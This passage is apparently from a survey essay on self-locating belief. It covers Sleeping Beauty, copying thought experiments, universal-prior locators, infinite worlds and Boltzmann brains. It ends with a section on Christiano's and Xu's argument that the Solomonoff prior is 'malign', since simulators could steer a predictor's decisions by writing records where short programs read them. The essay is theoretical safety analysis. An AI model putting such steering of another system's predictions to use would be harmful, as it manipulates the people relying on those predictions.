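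He adds an example by the philosopher John Pittard that is awkward for halfers. Four women go to sleep, and researchers secretly choose one at random as the Waker. They wake her three times during the night, each time with a different one of the other three, and afterwards they erase everyone's memory of it. Suppose Anna and Beth wake together. One of them must be the Waker, and their situations are exactly alike, so each should give herself a 1/2 chance of being the Waker. The thirder's method gives that answer. By the halfer's method, each gives herself a 1/4 chance and the other a 3/4 chance, and they still disagree after telling each other everything they know.

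*Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) defends 1/2 by asking what Beauty should plan on Sunday to believe when she wakes. If she plans to give heads probability *p*, she will do so once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Suppose the penalty for inaccuracy at each waking is (1 − *p*)² on heads and *p*² on tails. If she adds the penalties for the two tails wakings, her expected penalty is ½(1 − *p*)² + *p*², which is smallest at *p* = 1/3. If she averages them, it is ½(1 − *p*)² + ½*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 1/2. Adding favors 1/3 and averaging favors 1/2 under any measure of accuracy on which people expect their own probabilities to score best.

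Schwarz prefers averaging because of a case that involves copying but no amnesia. While Fred sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and rebuilds it on a moon called Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine also builds a second Fred on a moon called Tuesday. If Fred adds up penalties, he will wake with a confidence of 2/3 in tails, and he knows this the night before, when his confidence is still 1/2. Similarly, someone undecided about the many-worlds interpretation would grow steadily more confident in it just by staying alive, because it implies that they keep splitting. Schwarz thinks this is plainly wrong. Under the universal prior, locators that stay the same length after a split produce this drift, and locators that grow by one bit with each split avoid it.

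Yet Schwarz agrees with thirders about the evidence. The coin's two outcomes and the two days make four equally likely combinations, and being awake rules out heads on Tuesday, so Beauty's evidence supports heads to degree 1/3. He thinks the two camps answer different questions, one about what her present evidence supports and the other about how she should revise her earlier beliefs when she may lose information. Using the universal prior comes closer to answering the first question, because it weighs the programs that print what Beauty remembers on waking, regardless of what she believed on Sunday.

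Schwarz does not think the evidence favours 1/3 in Fred's case. If the coin lands heads, Beauty is asleep on Tuesday, but nobody is on the moon that day, so Fred's evidence arguably supports 1/2. This difference does not affect coordinate locators, because the address is the same length whether it points to a sleeping person or an empty spot on the moon.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against the standard halfer position, which goes back to David Lewis. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands, and can reason clearly in it. While dreaming, she has learned nothing about the coin, so her probability for heads is 1/2. Part of that 1/2 belongs to heads-and-Tuesday, because she doesn't know which morning it is. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday, so her probability for heads must fall below 1/2.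 If the four combinations of coin and day were equally likely in the dream, it falls to 1/3.

A halfer can object that dreams change the problem. Ackermans answers that the dream contains no evidence about the coin, and that a Beauty who does not dream can still work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed. The argument works only if the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday even on heads. Otherwise, in a Tuesday dream after heads, she would remember waking on Monday. Lewis and Elga both describe the experiment that way, but in Schwarz's version the researchers erase her memory only on tails.

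This difference also causes trouble for Schwarz's averaging rule, which covers every moment when the beliefs Beauty planned on Sunday next take effect. If she forgets Monday even on heads, those moments include Wednesday, so the Monday waking counts for only half of the heads world. Ackermans calculates that the rule gives 1/3 in Lewis's version, 3/7 in Elga's and 1/2 only in Schwarz's. In another variant, tails leads to a million wakings, and Beauty learns the date at once on all but the first two. The rule then makes her about 99.9998 percent sure of heads whenever she doesn't know the day.

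Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over moments Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all these versions. But Beauty should presumably also care how accurate she will be after someone tells her it is Monday. If she gives those later beliefs equal importance and uses the squared penalty, the best probability for heads is about 0.42.

Double halfers have a problem of their own, which Ackermans (2025) takes from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum in *A double-halfer embarrassment*. On Tuesday the researchers toss a second fair coin, which affects nothing. A double halfer who splits tails evenly between the days gives today's coin a 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8 chance of landing heads, while a thirder gives it 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.

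Thirders therefore have the better arguments about evidence, and the accuracy defence of 1/2 depends on details that seem irrelevant to the coin. Under the universal prior, these points support 1/3 only if the wakings have locators of equal length, and none of these arguments bears on whether they do.

### The chocolate game

The odds also have to make sense as copies are made and destroyed. In *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, Steiner tests this with a game for chocolate bars. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega copies you and later shoots one of the two copies, chosen by a fixed rule, without telling the survivor that there was ever another.

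Steiner assumes that after copying, a program needs one extra bit to specify which copy you are. Each copy then has probability 1/4, and heads keeps 1/2. He also assumes that once one copy is dead, the survivor's program no longer needs the extra bit, so heads and tails are again equally likely at that point. Omega offers three deals:

1. After the copying, you gain 2 bars if you are alone, and each copy loses 1.9. The expected gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.05 bars, so you accept.
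2. Before the shooting, the copy who will survive loses 0.5 bars and the copy who will die gains 1. You are equally likely to be either, so you accept.
3. After the shooting, you lose 2 bars if you were never copied and gain 2.1 if you were. At even odds this is worth 0.05 bars, so you accept again.

On heads you end up with nothing. On tails, the copy who dies loses 0.9 bars and the survivor loses 0.3. Each of the three deals you accepted looked favourable, but together they can only lose you chocolate.

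One commenter replied that Steiner had the odds wrong after the shooting. Solomonoff induction weighs programs for your whole history, and some of those programs follow the copy who dies. Finding yourself alive rules those out but doesn't change the lengths of the rest. The weights were 1/2 for being alone and 1/4 for being the survivor, so the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. The third deal is now worth 2.1/3 − 4/3, a loss of about 0.63 bars, so you refuse it.

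Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, reaches the same figure without using programs. He adds a second night to Fred's story. If the coin landed heads, the machine moves Fred to a third moon that night. If it landed tails, the machine moves only the Fred on Tuesday, and the Fred on Monday dies. A Fred who wakes on the third moon should raise his probability for heads from 1/2 to 2/3, because he was certain to survive heads and might not have survived tails. Schwarz doubts that Beauty can reason this way when she wakes on Wednesday, because amnesia erased her Monday beliefs without killing anyone. He thinks her probability for heads should probably be 1/2.

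Steiner was not fully persuaded. He suggested that if a program finds you as the person with a certain history, only one person fits after the shooting, so the program no longer needs the extra bit to tell the copies apart. The commenter answered that the dead copy is still part of the world's history, so the program still finds two people. A program could look for someone alive after a particular time *t*, but it would have to specify *t*, which multiplies its weight by about 2^(−K(*t*)).

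The survivor may be easy to pick out, for example because Omega always spares copy number 0. In that case, the short description was also available before the shooting, and the prior should have counted it from the start. If the survivor's locator is as short as the lone person's and the other copy's is one bit longer, heads has a probability of 2/5 when Omega offers the first deal. You would expect to lose 0.34 bars on that deal, so you would refuse it. Steiner's player gets into trouble by leaving this description out at first and counting it later.

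Another commenter pointed out that the odds depend on how the locator works. In a universe that contains one person and a vast number of paperclips, a program can find the person by searching for anything that isn't a paperclip. After the copying, the search finds two people and needs another bit to pick one out, and it still finds two after one of them dies. In a universe full of interesting things, the shortest locator might be a set of coordinates. Copying then gives programs a second place to point to, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3, and the shooting brings it back to 1/2. If the locator uses coordinates, you refuse the first deal and accept the other two.

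| Player | Heads after copying | Heads after shooting | Deals accepted | Bars if alone | Bars for the copy who dies | Bars for the survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner's | 1/2 | 1/2 | All three | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Uses a search | 1/2 | 2/3 | First and second | +2 | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Uses coordinates | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second and third | −2 | +1 | +1.6 |

Neither of the last two players loses in every case, so the game counts against Steiner's way of updating but not against either kind of locator. Schwarz also warns against relying on such traps, since he can build one for thirders. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. On waking, she can accept a second bet that costs $9 on heads and pays $6 on tails, but on tails it takes effect only if she accepts it on both days. If her probability for heads is 1/3 and she is confident that she would also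 accept on the other day, she accepts the second bet and loses a dollar overall however the coin lands.

### Where the second tails hypothesis comes from

Steiner later noticed another puzzle. Suppose you will wake in room A on heads, and in room A or room B on tails. After the toss but before the copying, you walk down a hallway. The hypotheses then seem to be heads and tails, with equal weights. After the copying there is a third, "tails, in room B". Ordinary updating eliminates hypotheses and rescales the rest, so it cannot explain the addition. And if "tails, in room B" accounts for your memories in the room, it accounts equally well for your memories in the hallway, so it is unclear why it wasn't already a hypothesis there.

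He answered that he had been mixing up two kinds of program. In Solomonoff induction, a program prints a stream that continues past the present, and it fits your data if the stream begins with that data. The programs he had been imagining print only your current memories.

With streams, all three programs have weight from the start. If they are equally long, tails already has a probability of 2/3 in the hallway, and even on the day before the toss. If a program needs one extra bit to follow a branch when you split, tails has a probability of 1/2 before and after the copying. The copying itself doesn't change the odds in either case, because nobody has observed anything unexpected.

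A probability of 2/3 for tails would match most people's records, though it looks like a mistake for a fair coin that nobody has tossed. Suppose everyone repeats the experiment many times, each with their own coin, and learns the result each time. People who get tails leave twice as many successors, so most of those alive at the end remember getting tails in about two-thirds of their tosses.

UDASSA uses the other kind of program, which prints a single observer-moment. Your moment in the hallway and your moment in the room are different strings, each with its own list of programs. Tails can therefore have probability 1/2 in the hallway and 2/3 in the room without any updating in between. The drawback is that UDASSA doesn't connect the two moments.

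### Which future moment to expect

Dai illustrated this gap in a comment on Christiano's 2011 post. A machine copies you at time 0, and at time 1 it copies the copy. At time 2 there are three people, one of whom is the original. Before any of this happens, should you expect to be the original at time 2 with probability 1/2 or 1/3?

Step-by-step updating gives a probability of 1/2 that you are the original, because you have an even chance of being the original after the first copying and the second copying does nothing to the original. The argument for 1/3 is that there are three people at the end and their observer-moments may have equal weights. If the machine keeps copying the newest copy until it has made ten copies, step-by-step updating still gives 1/2, but equal weighting gives 1/11.

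UDASSA gives each of the three final moments a weight but doesn't determine which of them continues your present one. You could divide your expectations among the later moments that remember this one, in proportion to their weights. This is consistent if locators follow people through their histories and use one more bit at each split, because each moment's weight then equals the combined weight of its successors. The weights at time 2 are then in the ratio 2 to 1 to 1, and your probability of being the original is 1/2 whether you calculate it directly or through time 1. If all moments have equal weights instead, the direct calculation gives 1/3, but going through time 1 gives 1/2, because you have a 1/2 chance of being the original at time 1 and are certain to remain the original after that.

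Dai described the pure UDASSA position as denying that there is such a thing as "remaining me" or "becoming my copy". You would make choices using the weights of the observer-moments, without linking the moments together. He saw this as a problem, because people's preferences seem to concern what they will experience next.

Jones and Müller (2024) argue in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* that present physical theories cannot always determine what an agent should expect, and the duplication of agents is one of their examples. A complete physical account of the copying machine predicts what every copy will see, but it gives you no probability of seeing what any particular copy sees.

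### Taking the next observation as basic

The physicist Markus Müller starts from the probability that UDASSA leaves out. Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, represents everything an observer experiences and remembers at one moment as a string of bits. If your observations so far are *x*_1, …, *x*_n, the chance that you observe *y* next is the probability that a universal computer prints *y* after it has printed those strings:

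M(*y* | *x*_1, …, *x*_n) = M(*x*_1, …, *x*_n, *y*) / M(*x*_1, …, *x*_n).

Müller does not treat this number as a measure of ignorance about which copy you are. He takes it to be an irreducible chance and does not assume an external world at the outset. He then argues that regularities in an observer's past will probably persist, and that observers will come to find themselves in what looks like a world with simple laws. (He applies the same formula to brains that form by chance.)

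The formula doesn't count copies or use a principle of indifference. Suppose you are copied, and one copy will read A on the door while the other reads B. Your odds of reading A rather than B are M(past, A) to M(past, B). If the two letters are equally easy to compute from your past, the odds are roughly even, although the choice of universal machine can still shift them.

As with Joe's numbered rooms, a long history of being copied can even out the odds. If you remember As and Bs in about equal numbers, with no pattern, your odds approach 1 to 1 as the record grows. But if you remember fifty As in a row, you should expect another A, even though one of your two successors is certain to read B. Elga's principle would give even odds in both cases.

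The same reasoning applies if nine copies will read A and one will read B. Some programs pick one of the ten copies at random, which makes A nine times as likely as B. Others pick one of the two letters at random, which makes them equally likely. After many repetitions of the experiment, most copies would remember reading A about nine times in ten, and those memories would favor the first kind of program. The first time, the odds depend on which kind is shorter.

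In Dai's example, the formula gives consistent answers because conditional probabilities multiply. If everyone learns at time 1 whether they are the original, and the odds at that point are even, the probability of being the original at time 2 is 1/2. If nobody learns anything until time 2, there is only one step, with three possible outcomes. The formula then allows 1/3, 1/2 or something else, depending on the shortest programs. So the answer can depend on what people observe along the way as well as on how many people there are at the end.

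Müller's postulates treat each observer's chances as basic, so they do not guarantee that your chances of seeing something match the chances a friend would calculate by watching you. He proves that the two will agree if you have made enough observations, and he accepts that they may differ in extreme cases. An outsider also cannot test the predictions about copying, because the outsider sees one copy read A and the other read B every time, whatever odds you had before entering the machine. Only the copies have a record to compare with those odds.

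## Infinitely many copies, and copies formed by chance

Nearly every case so far has had a finite number of copies, but the real universe may contain infinitely many. Bostrom (2002) noted in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that the cosmological theories then in favour implied an infinite world with infinitely many planets, stars and galaxies. According to Neal, theories with inflation, a very early period when space expanded enormously, imply that every possible observer exists infinitely many times. Infinitely many distant people would then have exactly your memories. Neal doubts whether regions we have had no contact with should count as part of our universe, but a rule for assigning odds ought to give an answer if they do.

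### Why equal shares fail

In another of Carlsmith's examples, God tosses a coin. On heads, he makes a million Joes in numbered rooms, and on tails, an endless row of Joes. If tails produced a billion Joes, the odds under SIA would be 1,000 to 1 in favour of tails, and if it produced a trillion, a million to 1. With infinitely many Joes, SIA gives tails a probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower. SIA also requires dividing that probability equally among the Joes, but infinitely many equal shares cannot add up to 1.

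Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, shows how a supporter of SIA could use surreal numbers to avoid being certain that the world is infinite. Surreal numbers include infinite and infinitely small quantities and obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If an infinite world starts with an infinitely small prior, multiplying it by the number of observers can give an ordinary probability. But the prior has to be chosen to cancel the multiplication, and Gunter admits that the bounds this method needs are arbitrary.

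SSA has trouble with the fraction *k/n*. If the reference class contains only Joes, everyone in it is a copy, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2, but that half still cannot be divided equally among the infinitely many Joes on tails. If the class also contains infinitely many other people, *k/n* is infinity divided by infinity. Gunter compares this to fishing, where catching a large fish normally suggests that most fish in the lake are large. If every lake holds infinitely many large fish and infinitely many small ones, it is unclear what the catch suggests. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* likewise concludes that SIA and SSA both become vacuous when every relevant class of observers is infinite.

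### A finite total for an endless row

With prefix-free locators, we can compare the two worlds by adding up the weights of their locators. Suppose that the world programs are equally long and that each locator gives the room number in gamma code. The numbers with *k* binary digits have a combined weight of 2^(−*k*), so the endless row weighs 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, leaving out the instruction that all the locators share. The first million rooms weigh 1 − 0.00000104. The totals differ by about one part in a million, so heads, the world with a million rooms, has a probability of 49.99997 percent.

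Other codes leave more weight for the distant rooms.

| How the locator writes the room number | Weight beyond room 1,000,000 in the endless row | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Elias gamma code | 0.0001% | 49.99997% |
| Binary, on Carlsmith's three-symbol machine | 0.03% | 49.992% |
| Elias delta code | 5.3% | 48.6% |

The near-even odds depend on these particular codes. Suppose that on another machine the first trillion rooms share half the total weight equally, and the later rooms share the rest. The million rooms on heads then have a total weight of only 1/2,000,000, so the probability of heads is about one in two million. The universal prior always gives an answer, but with a suitable choice of machine that answer can be as close to SIA's as you like.

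A universal prior also can't give equal odds to every Joe in an endless row. When room numbers are written in gamma code, the Joe in room 1 gets half of the row's total probability. Drawing a Joe at random doesn't help, because the machine would have to count the Joes first and would never finish.

The order of the rooms matters too. Suppose the doors in the endless row alternate between red and blue, starting with red. If the locator gives your room's position in gamma code, your probability of being behind a red door is 3/4. The same rooms could be listed as one red, two blue, one red, two blue, and so on, and every room would still be included because neither colour runs out. If the locator uses positions in this new list, the probability of red is 3/5. Both lists have short programs, so locators of both kinds count on a universal machine, and the odds depend on which list takes fewer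 bits to describe on that machine.

### Counting by density

*Is Many Likelier than Few?* suggests an alternative version of SIA that uses the density of observers instead of their number, partly so that finite and infinite universes can be compared on equal terms. An infinite universe is then favored only if it has more observers in a given volume.

In an infinite universe, density has to be a limit. Gunter's procedure is to choose a point, measure the density inside a ball around it, and let the ball grow. If the density settles down to a limit, the choice of starting point makes no difference, because two very large balls overlap almost completely. (This holds in flat space. In negatively curved space, much of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the starting point can matter.)

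The limiting density of observers can depend on the shape of the growing region used to measure it. Arntzenius and Dorr (2016), in *Self-Locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, develop a Bayesian framework for infinite populations, and Gunter borrows one of their examples. Observers fill four wedges of an infinite plane, each ten degrees wide and centred on a compass direction. Growing discs give a density of 40/360, or 11.1 percent. Growing squares give 8.7 percent if their sides face the wedges and 16.1 percent if their corners do. Gunter defends the disc because nothing in the physics favours one orientation of the square, and averaging over all orientations gives the same density as the disc.

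Sometimes the density has no limit. In Gunter's other example, empty and populated rings alternate around a small empty disc, and each ring has the same area as everything inside it. Measured out to the edge of each ring in turn, the density eventually alternates between about 1/3 and 2/3. With locators, if a program uses one bit to specify the central disc, two for the first ring, three for the second and so on, the populated rings get 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 of the total weight. If it writes the ring's number in gamma code, counting the disc as number 1, they get 1/4. Locators always give a total, even when the density has no limit, but you still have to choose a starting point and an order of counting.

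Density also leaves part of the original question open. A Joe can use it to work out that half the doors are red, but the only probability it can give for his being in room 1 is zero.

Cosmologists face the same choice, which they call the measure problem. In eternal inflation, where new universes form without end, each kind of universe contains infinitely many observers. *Anthropic Likelihood for the Cosmological Constant and the Primordial Density Perturbation Amplitude* (2011) considers three ways to make the comparison finite. They amount to counting observers in a region that expands with space, in a fixed physical volume, or in a Hubble volume, roughly the size of the observable universe.

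*Spacetime Average Density (SAD) Cosmological Measures* (2014) objects to methods that count observations up to some late time and then let that time go to infinity, because the result depends mainly on what the universe is like at very late times. It investigates measures that give those times less weight. A universal prior similarly gives late times less weight if specifying a late time takes more bits than specifying an early one.

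### The worry about Boltzmann brains

Some copies might have no history. In a hot gas, or in nearly empty space that never cools completely, particles occasionally arrange themselves into something orderly by chance. Given enough time, they will briefly form a working brain with your exact memories. Physicists call such an observer a Boltzmann brain.

Jones and Müller trace the idea to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who proposed that our orderly universe began as a huge chance fluctuation. Arthur Eddington objected that a fluctuation just big enough to produce one thinking being, now called a Boltzmann brain, would be far more common. The worry returned with modern cosmology because some standard models predict that the universe will settle at a fixed temperature slightly above absolute zero. It would then keep fluctuating for so long that Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber ordinary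 people.

Looking around doesn't settle the matter, since a brain can form with the memory of having just looked around. The counting rules disagree about what to conclude. Suppose two theories start with even odds, and each predicts one ordinary person with your data. On the short theory, the universe ends before any brains form. On the long theory, a trillion brains form, and a million of them have exactly your data while the rest experience chaos. (The numbers are invented.)

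| Rule | Probability of the long theory | Probability that you are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 99.9999% | 99.9998% |
| SSA, with every brain in the reference class | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| SSA, with only exact copies in the class | 50% | 50% |

If the reference class includes every brain, SSA lets you predict the end of the universe by reasoning alone. Gunter uses a similar case from the philosopher David Manley to argue that this makes SSA as presumptuous as SIA. Restricting the class to exact copies avoids the prediction, but then your orderly experience is no evidence that you live in an orderly world, which Gunter calls absurd. If none of the brains had your exact data, SIA would keep the two theories at even odds.

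### Hamlet in the library

People who like UDASSA hope that a Boltzmann brain takes so many bits to locate that it has almost no weight. Carlsmith illustrates this with a world that contains a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal, next to a library of all possible books of some fixed length greater than *Hamlet*'s. A program that takes the text of *Hamlet* from this world probably reads it from the pedestal, because an instruction to read the book there is much shorter than directions to a copy in the library, which corresponds to a Boltzmann brain.

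But the library contains a great many copies, and their weights add up. Suppose *Hamlet* takes a million bits and every book in the library has two million. There are 2^(2,000,000) books, so each has an address of two million bits. Of these books, 2^(1,000,000) begin with *Hamlet* and continue with something else. Together they weigh

2^(1,000,000) × 2^(−2,000,000) = 2^(−1,000,000).

If the books had three million bits, 2^(2,000,000) of them would begin with *Hamlet*, but each copy's address would also be a million bits longer, so the combined weight of these copies would stay the same. That weight equals the fraction of books that begin with *Hamlet*. The copy on the pedestal outweighs them because this fraction is tiny, and a long address for each copy would not be enough by itself.

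### How dense would the brains have to be?

Under coordinate locators, the same calculation applies to Boltzmann brains. Call one cubic metre for one second a cell, and assume the following:

- The history of the universe has 2^(10 billion) cells.
- A fluctuation produces your data only if it gets all 8 billion bits of a one-gigabyte observer-moment right by chance, so a given cell contains such a brain with probability 2^(−8 billion).
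- Reading out the observations takes the same number of bits for a person as for a brain.

The second assumption makes the brains too likely to form, since a real fluctuation would also have to put about 10^26 atoms in the right places. Even so, the history contains about 2^(2 billion) brains with your data, and one ordinary you.

If every cell has a 10-billion-bit address, each brain formed by chance has the same weight as you, so the odds favor the brains by 2^(2 billion) to 1. But a program can also locate a cell by counting from the Big Bang. Your position then takes about 330 bits, plus perhaps 20 for the length of the coordinates.

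| Addresses | Your weight | Combined weight of the brains | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally long | 2^(−10 billion) | 2^(−8 billion) | The brains |
| Short near the Big Bang | 2^(−350) | About 2^(−8 billion) | You |

The universal prior includes both kinds of program, and your 350-bit address outweighs everything else in the table, however long the universe lasts. The weights of all the addresses add up to at most 1, so if brains formed by chance are spread thinly and evenly, their combined weight is at most about their density. To match your weight, they would need a density of about one per 10^105 cells.

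The choice of machine matters much less here than for numbered rooms, because changing the length of your locator by a thousand bits would barely affect a lead of billions of bits.

If space is infinite, the 350-bit address may no longer be enough, because the program must first specify which part of space you are in. The odds then depend on how densely ordinary history produces copies with your data, compared with how densely random fluctuations do. Ordinary history also depends on luck, but it doesn't have to get every bit right by chance. For example, your memories of the Moon agree with one another because there is a Moon. If only a tenth of the 8 billion bits in your data depend on accidents, ordinary copies have a density of about 2^(−800 million) in the era when people exist, and still far outweigh the brains formed by fluctuations. This result also assumes that the program can specify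 that era in few bits. If all times had equally long addresses, a long enough future would again favour the brains.

### Searching for a brain

Müller examines two ways a program could search for a brain instead of giving its coordinates. He imagines a universe where a man called Bob has lived a full life on a planet, and where chance has also produced 10^90 brains with Bob's exact memories.

The first program scans the universe in a haphazard order until it finds a record of any observer's state, then keeps looking nearby for states that continue the record. This program is short, and if it prints Bob's memories, it has probably found them in a Boltzmann brain. But it would almost always print something else, so it adds very little to the weight of Bob's data. The second program searches specifically for a fluctuation with Bob's memories. It is certain to print the right data, but it must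 contain a full description of those memories to recognise them, so it is no shorter than a program that prints them directly.

A random draw from all observers fails for the same reason as the first search. Among the observers with your data whom it might pick, most would be brains, but the chance of picking anyone with your data is tiny. A draw limited to observers who live within a few billion years of the Big Bang needs some extra bits for the time limit and has a vastly better chance. (Deliberate simulations are another matter, since someone may put them where they are easy to find.)

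### What Müller concludes

In Müller's theory an observer is a state, not a particular lump of matter, so he considers it meaningless to ask which of the identical copies Bob is. He therefore does not use these results to show that Bob is the man on the planet, but asks what Bob will experience next. Counting copies suggests that Bob should expect chaos, by about 10^90 to 1. Under Müller's rule, the odds depend on how well each continuation fits the observations so far, not on the number of brains.

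Jones and Müller's short explanation is that thermal noise has no computable relation to the past of Freya, their example observer, so a program that prints her past is unlikely to go on to print that noise. This explanation is slightly incomplete, because each particular burst of noise is improbable, but there are so many possible bursts that together they might still be likely. A theorem in *Mind before matter* (2018) fills this gap. If all of an observer's earlier states have passed a computable test, such as whether the world still looks orderly, then after enough passes the next state will very probably pass too. The bursts of noise are therefore improbable even when taken together.

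The theorem takes the observer's past states as given, and the version of the theory Müller works out omits forgetting. Someone who suspects that her memories formed by chance a second ago will ask why she can treat them as a record of past tests. Müller would say that the suspicion has no meaning beyond what she will see next. That answer requires accepting his view of what observers are, whereas the calculation with cells requires only a world program and a locator.

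He also concludes that cosmologists cannot reject a theory merely because it predicts too many Boltzmann brains. Jones and Müller examine two arguments for rejecting such a theory, which they take from the physicist Sean Carroll. The first is that you would probably be a Boltzmann brain in the universe it describes, and you aren't one, so you don't live in that universe. The second is that the theory undermines itself, because a brain formed by chance would have no reason to trust the physics that led it to the theory.

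Both arguments assume that if *M* of your *N* copies are Boltzmann brains, your chance of having a Boltzmann brain's experiences next is *M/N*. Jones and Müller point out that physics cannot determine this chance, just as it could not for the copying machine. It comes from a principle of indifference, which must fail anyway when there are infinitely many copies. Replacing that principle with algorithmic probability leads to the opposite expectation for the same universe. Jones and Müller do not insist on this replacement, but use it to show how much the usual argument depends on the measure. Adlam, who denies that there are correct odds among copies, would also reject the step to *M/N*.

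Counting copies, as indifference does, is the better rule here for someone who wants as many copies as possible to predict correctly. If Bob and all 10^90 brains expect an ordinary next minute, only Bob is right, whereas everyone except Bob is right if they all expect chaos. To be able to trust her memories, a supporter of the universal prior has to accept a rule that misleads nearly everyone who follows it in such a universe.

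In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine views that favour some copies over others for this reason. They find such a bias attractive as an answer to scepticism, but argue that it leads to puzzles about deferring to known chances and to one's own future opinions. In Elga's coma case, anyone who favours being Al must become more confident of heads merely because he has woken, which conflicts with the known chance. With a bias as strong as the one against Boltzmann brains, he would be nearly certain of heads.

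## Simulated copies that are easy to locate

A brain that forms by chance could be anywhere, so its location nearly always takes many bits to describe. Someone who deliberately simulates a copy of your observations can choose where to put it, and may choose a place that takes very few bits to describe. Under the universal prior, that copy could get more weight than the original.

Paul Christiano made this argument in 2016, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains it in detail. Suppose you use the universal prior to make predictions, and two programs print everything you have observed so far. One simulates your world and reads the data from you. The other simulates a simpler world whose inhabitants have written down the same data, and reads their record. The inhabitants can choose how the record continues, so if the second program has more weight, your predictions will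 follow their choices. Xu calls the prior malign because such inhabitants could use it to steer other people's decisions.

### From a simple world to your data

The argument first assumes that a very short program can generate a world with intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. In a suitable programming language, the rules fit into about 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square of cells, and 2 more for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. He puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate, because there are only 2^64 patterns of that size and nobody knows whether any of them leads to life.

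The inhabitants must also control a place that short programs read. Once they know the laws of their world, they can work out which places have short descriptions, such as a cell that was on at the start. But the simplest instruction starts reading at time zero, before anyone exists to control the cell. Xu answers that a late starting time can also have a short description, if a short program computes the number. The ordinary program also has to specify when to start.

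Next, the inhabitants must be able to work out your observations and have a reason to copy them. They could learn what you observe by simulating your world. The simulation can run anywhere, since only its output has to be in the place that is easy to locate. They have a reason to copy your observations only if someone in your world uses the universal prior to make a decision that matters to the inhabitants. Someone who only wonders which of two rooms she woke up in gives them no such reason.

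Finally, the inhabitants change the record at the moment that matters. Xu argues that this doesn't make the program longer than one that prints your data unchanged, because the program contains only the laws, the starting pattern and the locator. The change follows from what the inhabitants decide, and their decisions follow from the laws, so the program doesn't have to specify the change separately.

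### What decides the odds

Inhabitants who want to influence many people will write many streams of data, so a program also needs bits to pick out yours. In the table, the 160,000 bits are Hutter's estimate for our physics, and the 330 bits specify the coordinates. The other figures are invented.

| Part of the program | Reads from you | Reads the inhabitants' record |
|---|---|---|
| World | 160,000 | 1,000 |
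| Place | 330 | 50 |
| Reading observations out of a brain | 10,000 | 0 |
| Picking your stream from the others they write | 0 | *s* |
| Total | 170,330 | 1,050 + *s* |

Suppose the inhabitants divide the easily located places among streams in proportion to each stream's ordinary weight. If they copy every stream that any program prints, picking out yours takes about as many bits as the ordinary program, which is 170,330 bits long. A program that reads your stream from their record is then longer than the ordinary program by about 1,050 bits, which specify their world and the place.

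They can gain an advantage only by leaving streams out. If the streams they copy have a fraction *f* of the total ordinary weight, each one's share grows by a factor of 1/*f*, which saves log2(1/*f*) bits. Therefore

odds of the record to the original = 2^(bits saved by selection − bits for their world and the place).

The length of the ordinary program cancels. With these figures, the record wins if selection saves more than 1,050 bits.

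| What the inhabitants copy | Bits saved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every stream | 0 | The original wins by 2^1,050 |
| Streams with a trillionth of the total weight | 40 | The original wins by 2^1,010 |
| Streams with 2^(−2,000) of the total weight | 2,000 | The record wins by 2^950 |
| Only yours | 170,330 | The record wins by 2^169,280 |

The last row is misleading, because something has to lead the inhabitants to you and nobody else. Unless their world happens to do this anyway, the program for their world needs extra bits to make it do so, and these cancel the saving.

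### How many bits can selection save?

Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a universal machine that suits a given group of simulators, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all other worlds and decisions saves the simulators 30 to 40 bits, which is less than the 128 bits he allows for their world alone.

But he also thinks that the fact that you are using the prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision amounts to at least a megabyte of information, or 8 million bits, which is far more than the simulators need. That estimate looks too high, because selection can't save more bits than the ordinary program contains. Even with a million bits for reading out a brain, the ordinary program has only about 1.2 million, unless chance events add a great deal to it. Xu also concedes that the estimate is somewhat circular.

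A larger saving in bits could come from leaving out data streams that don't belong to observers. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) borrows an example from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who points out that the universal prior allows data to come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The ordinary program therefore has to specify that it reads from a brain or an instrument, whereas simulators who care only about decision-makers never copy the dust. Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument because the simulators also have to specify which planet they are copying, but he changed his mind when he saw that their interest in decision-makers already narrows down most of that choice. He says he can't tell whether the laws of their world take more bits to describe than the way to find an observer in yours, which he sees as the remaining question.

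The puzzle of why you are not a quark has practical consequences here. If the universal prior took it as given that you are an observer, as SSA and SIA do, the ordinary program would no longer need to specify that information, and the simulators' advantage would shrink to the 30 or 40 bits that come from choosing machines and decisions. On Xu's figure of 128 bits for specifying the simulators' world, the odds would then favour the original by at least 2^88 to 1. One reviewer of Xu's post favours a theory of this kind, whose hypotheses describe the world without pointing to the predictor's own data. The reviewer expects it to remove the simulators' "astronomical advantage", though not every simulation hypothesis. Another commenter replied that simulators would still benefit from concentrating on the decisions they care about.

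### Counting simulations instead

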